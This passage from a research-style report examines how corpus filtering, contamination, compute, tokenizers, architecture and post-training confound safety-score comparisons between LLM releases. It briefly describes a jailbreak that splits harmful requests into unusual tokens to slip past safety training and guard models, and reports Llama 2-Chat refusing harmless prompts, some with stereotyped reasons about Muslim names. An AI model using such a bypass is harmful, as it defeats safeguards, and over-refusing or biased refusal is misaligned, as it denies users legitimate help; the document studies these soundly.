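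| Corpus | Median length in tokens | Toxic by classifier (% of documents) | Toxic by word list (% of documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages from 2019) | 227 | 5.75 | 0.01 |
| The Pile | 361 | 8.27 | 7.67 |
| RedPajama (a reconstruction of Llama 1's corpus) | 514 | 10.3 | 7.88 |
| OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | 634 | 16.47 | 13.8 |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 4,582 | 9.56 | 17.0 |

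C4's builders discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words", so a second word list matches almost nothing in the corpus, but the classifier still marks one document in seventeen. A corpus will therefore look very clean if its developer filters it with one kind of detector and then reports a count from the same kind.

The corpus of academic papers is the most toxic as measured by the word list. One likely reason is that papers are long. If a detector wrongly marks one sentence in a thousand as toxic, with errors independent of each other, it will mark about 1 per cent of documents with 10 sentences but 18 per cent of documents with 200. Papers on medicine, law or prejudice also use terms that count as offensive elsewhere. The percentage of documents marked toxic therefore depends on their length as well as their content.

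Llama 2's figure of about 0.2 per cent should be treated with the same caution. The roughly fiftyfold gap between it and the 10.3 per cent for RedPajama does not establish that Meta's second corpus was that much cleaner than its first, because Meta used a different classifier, with its own cut-off, and gave each document a single score. Elazar and colleagues count a long article if it contains one offensive sentence, which might hardly change a score for the whole document. The cut-off alone can also make a large difference, since the same classifiers marked roughly five times as much of Dolma at one threshold as at the other. To compare two corpora, a researcher would have to run one classifier over both, using the same threshold and unit of text, and preferably report the result at several thresholds.

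The ranking of two corpora can depend on the method of counting even when the detector is the same. A search for text in the form of an email address finds 46.2 million matches in the Pile and 35.2 million in RedPajama. Elazar and colleagues checked a sample from each by hand and found that all of RedPajama's sampled matches were real addresses, but only 43 per cent of the Pile's were. This lowers the estimate for the Pile to about 19.9 million, fewer than in RedPajama. But RedPajama is more than three times as large, so the Pile has more addresses per million tokens, about 70 compared with 34. This rate is the relevant figure for two models trained on equal amounts of text, because it determines how many addresses are in each model's training data.

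### The date of the web pages

Two corpora built with identical rules would still differ if their builders collected the pages in different years. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have pasted answers from it and other chatbots into forums, blogs and product pages, and have written a great deal about how chatbots behave. A base model trained on recent pages has therefore had more opportunity to learn that a polite refusal can follow a question, or that the speaker in a dialogue may be an AI system. If the model continues a hostile prompt with a refusal, its toxicity score falls, and someone comparing releases would wrongly attribute the drop to the developer's filters rather than to a change in the web.

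How much chatbot text can explain the differences between two models depends on the age of their training data. The Pile appeared almost two years before ChatGPT. Dolma's web pages come from 25 Common Crawl snapshots, the newest from early February 2023, and its Reddit posts end in March 2023. Only a small part of Dolma could contain ChatGPT's output, so chatbot text is unlikely to explain a large difference between Pythia and the first OLMo. It is a more plausible explanation for later models, but a model's release year is a poor guide to the age of its training text. Researchers need the snapshot dates, which Meta has not disclosed for any recent Llama.

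Anyone with access to a corpus can search it for phrases that suggest chatbot text, such as "as an AI language model". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents an index for exact searches of this kind across very large web corpora. The count would be rough, because most chatbot answers contain no such phrase and a newspaper article mocking the phrase would be counted too. A rise from one snapshot to the next would still be informative if the filtering stayed the same.

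Removing duplicates can change the age of a corpus, as Penedo and colleagues found by accident when building FineWeb, an open corpus from the company Hugging Face. They applied the same basic filters to 96 snapshots of the web, then worked backwards from the newest, deleting any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but test models trained on the result did little better than models trained with the duplicates left in. To see why, they took a snapshot from late 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and another on 171 billion tokens from the discarded pages. The discarded pages produced the better model. The surviving pages contained more advertisements and strings of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online and turn up again in later crawls. Removing duplicates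 across snapshots had therefore changed both the quality of the old pages and their share of the corpus. When Penedo and colleagues instead removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and scores rose to the level of a strong earlier corpus.

A laboratory could use these snapshots to train one model on pages from 2019 and another on pages from 2023, with the same filters for both. This would separate the effect of the pages' date from the effect of filtering, but it would not separate the effect of chatbot text from that of other changes to the web over those four years. Isolating the effect of chatbot text would require controlled training runs in which only the text about AI differs.

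### Text that resembles the test

Benchmark questions also appear in web corpora. According to *Infini-gram mini*, some benchmarks use questions that were already online, other quizzes copy from benchmarks, and papers and blogs quote individual questions as examples. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets and found that RedPajama contains every question in COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, while the Pile contains 1.2 per cent of them. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) similarly finds that Llama 1's corpus overlaps more than the Pile does with 12 of 13 benchmarks. But overlap does not always raise the score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates both the overlap and the resulting gain. Both are high on two commonsense tests. On SQuAD, a reading test, and MATH, a set of competition problems, many questions count as overlapping under a lenient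 definition, but there is no gain.

Training on similar tasks can also raise a model's benchmark score, even if the model never saw the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task." Developers can do it deliberately, for example by adding instruction examples to the pretraining text, as Ai2 did for the April 2024 version of OLMo. They can also do it indirectly, by choosing a data mix because test models trained on it did well on benchmarks, as Meta did for Llama 3. The practice is legitimate, but it makes models of different generations hard to compare.

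To see how much it matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy and C is the computation spent on pretraining. Accuracy stays at r, the accuracy of random guessing, until log C reaches c, then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

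They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones. On both tests the gap between the groups shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero, with the newer models very slightly behind on MMLU. Choosing the best of several learning rates for the newer models alone put them only half a point ahead.

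Two further experiments make it less likely that fine-tuning on this scale hid real differences by teaching every model the same things. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the original gaps between generations. The second experiment needed no fine-tuning. On MMLU, a model is normally given four lettered options and picks a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model rated most probable as a continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage disappeared. On two tests that normally use this continuation method, newer models had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge was therefore skill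 at answering multiple-choice questions.

On MMLU, the Pythia models had scored well below Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. After the same practice, scores in all three families rose with training computation along nearly the same trend. The adjustment is based on the assumptions that practice after pretraining works much like practice during it, and that the models had enough practice that more would not help. It also compares models at equal training computation, so it doesn't measure a real advantage of recent models, which can match older ones while costing far less to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train.

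MMLU and GSM8K are not safety tests, but some tests of truthfulness and social bias also use lettered options, and newer models could gain on those for the same reason. A test like ToxiGen, in which the model continues a sentence, is less susceptible to this. The remedy, fine-tuning on practice questions, needs care because questions about common misconceptions would change the behaviour that a truthfulness test measures. Neutral questions may be enough, since the practice questions for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on the two rewritten tests, one about school science and the other about everyday events.

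### A pair of corpora that differ in duplication

EleutherAI trained Pythia at eight sizes on the ordinary Pile, and again on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Both versions use the same architecture, tokenizer, training settings and number of tokens. Comparing them comes closer to isolating a single property of the data than comparing Pythia with OLMo does.

Deduplicating the corpus changes more than one thing, though. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that the ordinary corpus has 300 billion tokens and the deduplicated one has 207 billion. Since every Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens, the deduplicated models train on their whole corpus once and almost half of it a second time, whereas the ordinary models train on some documents many times and others once. Removing duplicates probably also shifts the balance between sources, because the Pile's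 builders had repeated some sources and not others.

Researchers can avoid the second pass over the data by stopping early. *Pythia* (2023) includes benchmark results for the last checkpoints before the deduplicated models begin that pass, and it plots several benchmarks throughout training for both the original and deduplicated models. Earlier work had found that duplicates make training less efficient. Elazar and colleagues cite Pythia as evidence against this, noting that the Pile has less web text than other corpora. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) tracked the weights through 143 checkpoints and found that they developed similarly in both versions. So removing nearly a third of the tokens had little visible effect on these measures.

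None of them concerns toxicity or truthfulness, on which the two versions could still differ. Both sets of models are public, so this could be tested without training new ones. Any difference in toxicity would have to come from duplication, its side effects or seed noise, because the tokenizer, architecture and amount of training are the same. For the smaller sizes, the repeated runs in PolyPythias would indicate how large a difference seed noise alone can produce.

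## Compute, tokenizer and architecture as rival explanations

The two versions of Pythia share a tokenizer, an architecture and a token count, so none of these can explain a difference in toxicity between them. Successive releases rarely have all three in common. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, all three changed along with the corpus, and each could have changed a safety score even if the corpus had stayed the same. Researchers have trained models that isolate some of these effects, but mostly to study knowledge, reasoning or the handling of long documents.

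### Compute

Doubling the token count gives a model twice as much text and, if each weight update still uses the same number of tokens, twice as many updates. To separate these effects, a laboratory could train one model for two passes over a corpus and another for one pass over a corpus twice as large. Both would receive the same number of updates, but only the second would train on new text in the second half of training.

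Analysts usually estimate the training computation, or compute, of a dense model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10²² operations and Llama 3 8B about 7.2 × 10²³, more than eight times as many. More compute generally makes a model more capable, meaning better at tests of knowledge and reasoning, and some safety tests reward the same abilities. To avoid repeating a common misconception, for instance, it helps to know the fact that contradicts it.

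In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They gave 27 base models and 26 chat models twelve capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and standardised the scores on each. A model's capabilities score is a weighted sum of its twelve results, with the weights chosen by principal component analysis to capture as much of the variation among models as possible. This score accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among the base models. Llama 2 7B Chat scores −1.86 and Llama 3 8B Instruct 1.10, so comparing these two assistants also means comparing a weaker model with a stronger one.

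For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation with this score. The correlation is 100 per cent if the two measures rank the models identically and −100 per cent if they rank them in reverse order. They did the same for training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models. They reversed the safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

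| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing less stereotyping | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4 | −15.2 |
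| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3 | −17.5 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knowing less that could help make weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

In the same set of chat models, two ordinary capability tests correlate at 67.5 per cent on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability at least as strongly as one capability test typically does with another. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress in safety, and they estimate that around half of the benchmarks they examined are open to it. A developer could do this without meaning to mislead, by crediting a higher TruthfulQA score to better data filtering.

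For the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, the error would go the other way. If a developer removes hazardous biology from a corpus and also trains the new model for much longer, the model may still score higher than its predecessor on WMDP, where a higher score counts as less safe, because it is more capable in general. A reader comparing the two scores could then conclude that the filter had failed, when it had kept the increase smaller than it would otherwise have been.

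The correlations in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39 per cent in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the figures for CrowS-Pairs, the jailbreaks and ambiguous BBQ are compatible with no relationship. The effective number of models is even smaller, because models from the same family resemble each other. The two halves of BBQ also behave differently. On the questions that contain enough information to settle the answer, the correlation with capability is 76.8 per cent, so comparing two releases by their total BBQ scores would mix reading ability with bias.

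These correlations do not isolate the effect of compute, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to have newer corpora. The four Llama 2 base models are better evidence, since Meta trained all of them on the same data mix and the same 2 trillion tokens. Their TruthfulQA scores rise by 17 points from 7B to 70B, with about ten times the compute. This 17-point rise is ten times the average difference between Llama 1 and Llama 2 at matching sizes. The two results support each other even though Ren and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of the test and Meta had the models write answers.

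This allows a rough estimate for the step from Llama 1 to Llama 2. If the score rises with the logarithm of compute, and extra tokens help as much as extra weights, then doubling the tokens should add about 5 points at the two smaller sizes, and the 43 per cent increase at the two larger sizes should add about 2.6. The average gain over the four sizes would be 3.9 points, whereas Meta measured 1.7. Both assumptions are crude, but if they are roughly right, the extra training could account for the whole improvement in truthfulness, without any contribution from the new data mix.

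Toxicity does not follow the same pattern. The main text of *Safetywashing* includes no test of toxic continuations, and the Llama 2 models' ToxiGen scores go up and down as the models get larger. Compute may well affect toxicity, but researchers have no measured trend to subtract. Ren and colleagues also advise repeating their analysis as training methods change, so correlations among models from 2024 and earlier may not hold for 2026 assistants.

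Longer pretraining can also change how a model responds to later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on the same examples. One of their datasets, Anthropic-HH, records people's judgements about which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. They chose the best learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

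The base model improved throughout pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. All the checkpoints come from one run, so a new data mix cannot explain the decline.

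The learning rate could, however. It falls during a pretraining run, so the later checkpoints also had a lower one when Ai2 saved them. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights:

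θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ).

Here θ stands for the trained weights, Σ for the spread of the weights before training, and γ for the strength of the noise. Noise of the same strength damaged a model's predictions more the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, the gains from further pretraining outweigh this sensitivity, but if the changes to the weights are large enough, the modified model eventually gets worse as pretraining continues. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

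It is uncertain whether this decline matters for the releases in this comparison. In OLMo-1B, it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per weight, and they leave open whether it would appear later. If only the ratio of tokens to weights mattered, Olmo 3 7B, at about 870, would be well short of the threshold, and Llama 3 8B, at about 1,900, would be somewhat closer. Springer and colleagues evaluated instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, but did not measure whether longer pretraining makes refusals easier or harder to train. If it does either, the same safety training could produce different assistants from two base models with the same data mix but different token counts.

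### Tokenizer

A tokenizer converts a prompt into a list of numbers, one for each token, before the model processes it. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s", so the same prompt can reach two models as different sequences. The differences grow when spelling is unusual. If someone disguises an insult by replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, a tokenizer may break the word into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. Two models with different tokenizers could therefore differ in how reliably they recognise the insult, even if they were trained on the same abusive posts.

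The tokenizer can also affect toxicity tests that ask a model to continue a prompt. If the prompt ends in the middle of a word or with a space, the model may continue it strangely, because token boundaries rarely fell there in its training data. Also, if a test stops every model after 20 tokens, a model with longer tokens writes more text and has more opportunity to write something offensive.

Measures based on a model's prediction error need a correction. The usual loss is the average, over tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 2⁻⁹⁶ to the same 120-byte sentence. They predict it equally well. But if the first model's tokenizer cuts it into 24 tokens and the second's into 30, their losses are 4 bits and 3.2 bits per token, and the second model looks better. Dividing by the length of the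 text instead removes the discrepancy:

bits per byte = (loss per token in nats × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and dividing a value in nats by ln 2 converts it to bits. Both models in the example score 0.8 bits per byte. Because Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different tokenizers, a comparison of how readily they predict a collection of hateful sentences should use bits per byte. This puts their scores in the same unit, but the models could still differ because of how their tokenizers affected training.

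To measure that influence, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each uses the Llama 3.2 architecture and has about a billion weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The tokenizers come from existing models and range from 259 entries, in one that reads single bytes, to more than 250,000. The models started from the same weights, including those for any entry that their tokenizers share, such as a common English word. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and the rest divided equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

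Even this design could not hold everything fixed. A hundred billion tokens is about 100 gigabytes of text with the byte-level tokenizer but 471 with Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer, so the models were trained on very different amounts of text. Giving every model the same text would have made the number of training steps vary, which Altıntaş and colleagues judged the greater problem. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain the differences in robustness they were studying.

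For their own test, they took simple questions that most of the models answer correctly, such as the capital of France, and altered the wording or typography without changing the meaning. The changes included spelling mistakes, missing accents, lookalike letters and decorative Unicode characters. They then measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost. The average loss ranged from 17 per cent with TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 entries built from English text, to 27 per cent with Mistral's Tekken. With decorative characters, the models lost 53 per cent on average, but the model using XGLM's tokenizer, which first converts such characters to plain letters, lost only 11 per cent.

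Increasing the model's size did not help much. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average loss was 26 per cent for models of 300 million and 1 billion weights and 22 per cent for one of 7 billion. Robustness to odd spelling therefore seems to depend more on the tokenizer than on model size, at least in this range.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested the same 14 models on a wider set of standard benchmarks in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. The gap between the best and worst average scores within a language ranged from 3.4 to 8.0 points, with a mean of 4.5. On one test of analogies, scores ranged from 36 to 82 per cent. Even with identical recipes, the best and worst of 14 models would typically differ by about 3.4 standard deviations of seed noise. For chance alone to produce a gap of 4.5 points, the standard deviation would have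 to be about 1.3 points. That is more than Madaan and colleagues found on most single tests, and an average over many tests should vary less than a single one, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is less clear which property of a tokenizer affects performance. A larger vocabulary needs more weights, so the 14 models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion weights, and some of the effect may come from size. But three tokenizers with about 256,000 entries each ranked far apart. Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 measures of a tokenizer, including how strongly it compresses text, on these models and two other collections, and none predicted performance reliably. So a researcher comparing two releases cannot use their tokenizers' properties to estimate the effect of the change and subtract it. The effect may also be much smaller for two similar tokenizers than for the extremes in this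 collection. Ai2's own test of its tokenizer switch for OLMo 2 found a difference of less than a point on standard questions.

None of these benchmarks measures toxicity, refusal or social bias. The closest evidence on safety comes from splitting the same prompt into tokens in different ways for a single model. In *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck found that splitting a harmful request in unusual ways can get it past a model's safety training while preserving its meaning. The altered requests also got past Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models that screen prompts for harmful content. Safety behaviour can therefore depend on token boundaries, but in these tests an attacker chose the boundaries, whereas a release with a new tokenizer changes them for every user.

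A more direct test is now possible at the scale of a real release. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B into a model that reads bytes. A small network groups the bytes into patches about as long as Olmo 3's tokens, Olmo 3's own layers process the patches, and another small network predicts the next bytes. They first froze Olmo 3's layers and trained the new parts on 9.8 billion tokens to reproduce the original model's behaviour. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens. The text came from Olmo 3's pretraining mix, plus 75 million tokens of exercises about the characters in words.

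| Group of tests | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and spelling | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Answering questions and completing text | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Minixhofer and colleagues gave an unconverted Olmo 3 the same additional training as Bolmo, and they attribute most of the remaining gap between Bolmo and Olmo 3 to that training rather than to the conversion. The 6.4-point fall in mathematics may therefore not come from reading bytes. Part of Bolmo's large gain on character tasks could come from the added exercises, but Bolmo still did better than the unconverted model after both had trained on them.

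Bolmo's evaluation includes no safety benchmark, but Bolmo and Olmo 3 are both public, so anyone could run the same toxicity test on them. Bolmo was trained to imitate a model that had already been trained on trillions of subword tokens, and it probably inherited that model's behavior. A difference in toxicity would therefore show how much the form of the input matters to a model that is already trained, but not how Olmo 3 would have turned out if it had been trained on bytes from the start.

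### Architecture

A model's architecture determines how it combines the tokens it has read, and so how much it learns from each passage. A model with a better architecture could learn more from the same corpus and score higher on any safety test that rewards knowledge. The architecture could also change how well the model uses the beginning of a long conversation, which might contain an instruction to refuse certain requests.

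Ai2 has released two models that are nearly matched except in architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7B model closely comparable to Olmo 3 7B, except that recurrent layers replace the sliding-window attention layers, three for every layer of full attention. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* explains that attention uses a record of earlier tokens that grows with the text, whereas recurrent layers keep only a running summary. Ai2 trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, about as many as it used for Olmo 3 7B.

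The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. It also improved by 14.1 per cent on RULER, a test of long inputs, at a length of 64,000 tokens. Ai2 (2026) described the MMLU result in its March newsletter as "2× data efficiency", which is accurate because the model needed about half as much text. The gain came from the architecture, as the training text was closely matched, but someone who knew only that a new model had equalled its predecessor with half the tokens would probably credit better text.

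The direction of the result is more certain than the exact saving of 49 per cent. MMLU accuracy tends to rise slowly late in training, so a lead of a point or two can correspond to a great many tokens, and the comparison involves one released model of each kind.

At equal token counts, the hybrid has in effect had about twice as much training as Olmo 3, judged by MMLU. Matching two releases on tokens, or on the compute estimate 6 × N × D, would therefore not make them equally capable. If truthfulness rises with capability here, as it does in Ren and colleagues' data, the hybrid should also do somewhat better on TruthfulQA, even without better training data. MMLU and RULER measure knowledge and the use of long inputs, so neither result establishes whether the hybrid is more truthful, less toxic or more likely to refuse.

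The hybrid's advantage varies by type of token. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares the two designs' predictions token by token. According to Ai2's account, the hybrid's lead nearly disappears on closing braces in code and on tokens that complete a phrase already present in the passage, and it shrinks as the repeated phrase gets longer. The lead remains on words that carry meaning and do not repeat earlier text. Ai2 also used three 1B models, one with attention, one hybrid and one purely recurrent, to test whether losses on selected kinds of token distinguish architectures better than a single average loss.

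The same approach could be useful for safety. Two models could have nearly equal average losses and still differ on the few words that make a sentence abusive, because the average also covers punctuation, names and everything else. Ai2 chose its categories to compare architectures, but a researcher could instead compare Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid on slurs, threats or the opening words of a refusal.

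Smaller changes in architecture can also have large effects, especially in combination. Llama 3 adapts unusually easily to long inputs, and as Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026) points out, outsiders struggled to identify why because Meta keeps the training data private. Developers also differ in how they extend context. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's context was extended before midtraining, that of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 after midtraining, and that of GLM 4.5 after supervised fine-tuning. Ai2 extended Olmo 3's context using 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B model, about a third of them from long documents. Comparing the finished models cannot separate the effects of the corpus, the architecture and the timing of this extra stage.

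*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) removes two of those explanations by holding the data, the tokenizer and the extension recipe fixed. Its 26 models, all with about 7 billion weights, differ in four features: normalisation, grouped-query attention, pretraining context length and sliding-window attention. Each harmful choice appears in Olmo, Llama or Qwen models. One harmful choice did little damage, but three or more together lowered long-context performance by up to 47 per cent. Several of the other designs did better than Llama 3's. Much of the variation between model families that might have looked like an effect of data therefore comes from architecture.

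The result also weakens a common way of ruling out architecture. Developers often test one change at a time and adopt it if the scores hardly move, as Meta did with Llama 2's new attention design. If the effects compound, several changes can each pass such a test and still do serious harm together. This is the same interaction problem as in the invented toxicity example, but here it arises within the recipe itself. Regressions over many released models can easily miss such interactions too, because they estimate an average effect for each feature.

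*Cracks in the Foundation* also reports that the damage did not show up in the loss on short texts or in the usual validation data. It appeared only when the researchers extended the context, though doing so early in pretraining was enough to reveal it. A developer's report that a new architecture left the loss unchanged is therefore weak evidence that it left other behaviour, such as toxicity or refusal, unchanged.

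The work took more than 170,000 GPU hours, about an eighth of the processor time Ai2 spent on Olmo 3 32B. The total was this low because training stopped early. According to the card for one of the models, Ai2's *G pre 8kv 8k 14k SWA*, it was trained on 150 billion tokens, about a fortieth of Olmo 3 7B's total, and the models are very poor at most tasks. They have seen almost no examples written as instructions, so they are unsuitable for testing refusals. The 47 per cent figure concerns long inputs and doesn't indicate how large any effect on safety would be. However, a base model can continue a hostile sentence without instruction training. Ai2 has published all 26 models, with checkpoints from before and after the context extension, so a researcher could run ToxiGen on them to measure how much toxicity scores vary when only the architecture changes.

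## How post-training hides or imitates a data effect

A difference between two base models, whether from the corpus, the tokenizer or the architecture, appears in the finished assistants only if it survives post-training. Developers use post-training to change how a model handles hostile and dangerous prompts, and they revise the recipe with each release. Post-training can therefore remove a difference that the corpora caused, or create one that a reader wrongly attributes to the corpora.

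### How far post-training moves the scores

Touvron and colleagues ran ToxiGen and TruthfulQA on Llama 2 before and after post-training, and on two other open model families from 2023, MPT and Falcon. Lower scores are better on ToxiGen, and higher scores are better on TruthfulQA.

| Model | ToxiGen, base (%) | ToxiGen, assistant (%) | TruthfulQA, base (%) | TruthfulQA, assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
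| MPT 7B | 22.32 | 16.33 | 29.13 | 29.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 14.53 | 7.89 | 25.95 | 28.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25 | 0.00 | 33.29 | 57.04 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.10 | 0.00 | 41.86 | 62.18 |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19 | 0.02 | 43.45 | 67.20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60 | 0.01 | 50.18 | 64.14 |

Post-training brought the ToxiGen score of every Llama 2 model to almost zero. The four models' scores differed by up to 4.9 points before post-training and by only 0.02 afterward. If a more toxic corpus had raised one base model's score by 5 points, the assistant built from it would probably still have scored close to zero, and running ToxiGen on the assistant would not have revealed the effect of the corpus.

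Among the 7B models, post-training creates differences instead. MPT and Llama 2 are about a point apart as base models and 16 points apart as assistants. Falcon's base model is 6.7 points less toxic than Llama 2's, but its assistant is 7.9 points more toxic. Someone who saw only the assistants and knew that the three developers had used different corpora could easily conclude that Llama 2's corpus was the cleanest.

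Post-training also has a large effect on truthfulness. It raised the Llama 2 models' scores by 20 points on average, about twelve times the average change from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The 70B base model scores 6.7 points higher than the 34B base model, but the 70B assistant scores 3.1 points lower than the 34B assistant, a difference small enough to be chance.

These figures reflect the combined effect of everything Meta did in post-training. In a separate experiment, Touvron and colleagues varied only the amount of safety data. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model six times on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, adding 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. They scored the answers with two reward models that Meta had trained on human preferences, one to rate safety and the other to rate helpfulness.

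The average safety score rose steeply as the safety data increased, and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the helpfulness score stayed level. All six variants share one set of pretrained weights, so differences in pretraining data cannot explain the improvement. Even in the variant with the most safety data, safety examples make up only about a tenth of the fine-tuning data. The safety reward model was trained on Meta's own judgements of safe answers, so it may have rated the variants more favourably than an outside test would.

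More safety data also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. So a newer assistant that refuses more often may simply have had more safety examples in fine-tuning.

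Developers also keep adjusting post-training after they finish the base model. Meta employed people to attack successive versions of the 7B assistant and used their findings for further training. At first, an attacker found 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a violating answer. After several rounds, the rate fell to 0.45.

### Stereotypes behind refusals

A model that scores zero on ToxiGen may still have the stereotypes behind the test. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) took the stereotypes in ToxiGen's hateful examples and wrote harmless sentences that might bring them out, such as one about a person boarding a plane. They filled in names associated with ten demographic groups, and common names of white Americans for comparison. They ran each of the resulting 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models, Llama 1 7B and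 three Llama 2 assistants, and labelled all 21,504 outputs by hand.

| Model (% of its outputs) | Harmless answer | Partial or failed answer | Refusal | Harmful refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 91 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 74 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 75 | 5 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 55 | 1 | 35 | 9 | 0 |

In a harmful refusal, the model declines and gives a reason that contains the stereotype. Llama 2-Chat 7B refused to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, on the grounds that references to violent acts are inappropriate. When the name was John, it completed the same sentence with a flight to Hawaii. The three assistants refused 22, 27 and 40 per cent of the prompts with Muslim names, compared with 2, 4 and 26 per cent of those with white American names. Chehbouni and colleagues trained the type of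 classifier that Meta had used for ToxiGen, and it marked none of the outputs as toxic, presumably because the refusals are polite.

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that safety training masks the biases in the training data, and they call for better pretraining corpora. Their evidence only partly supports the claim about masking, because their baseline was Llama 1 rather than the Llama 2 base model. The association between Muslim names and violence may come from Llama 2's pretraining data. Alternatively, safety training could have taught or strengthened it, if names like Mohammed often appeared in the prompts that Meta wanted the model to refuse. Running the same sentences on the Llama 2 base models would help distinguish these explanations. In comparisons between releases, an automatic toxicity score can therefore fall to zero while the model still treats the groups differently.

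### Testing base models instead

One remedy is to compare base models, which have had no post-training, as Meta did with Llama 1 and Llama 2. But a base model has no built-in format for receiving questions, so the researcher has to choose one, and that choice can determine the result.

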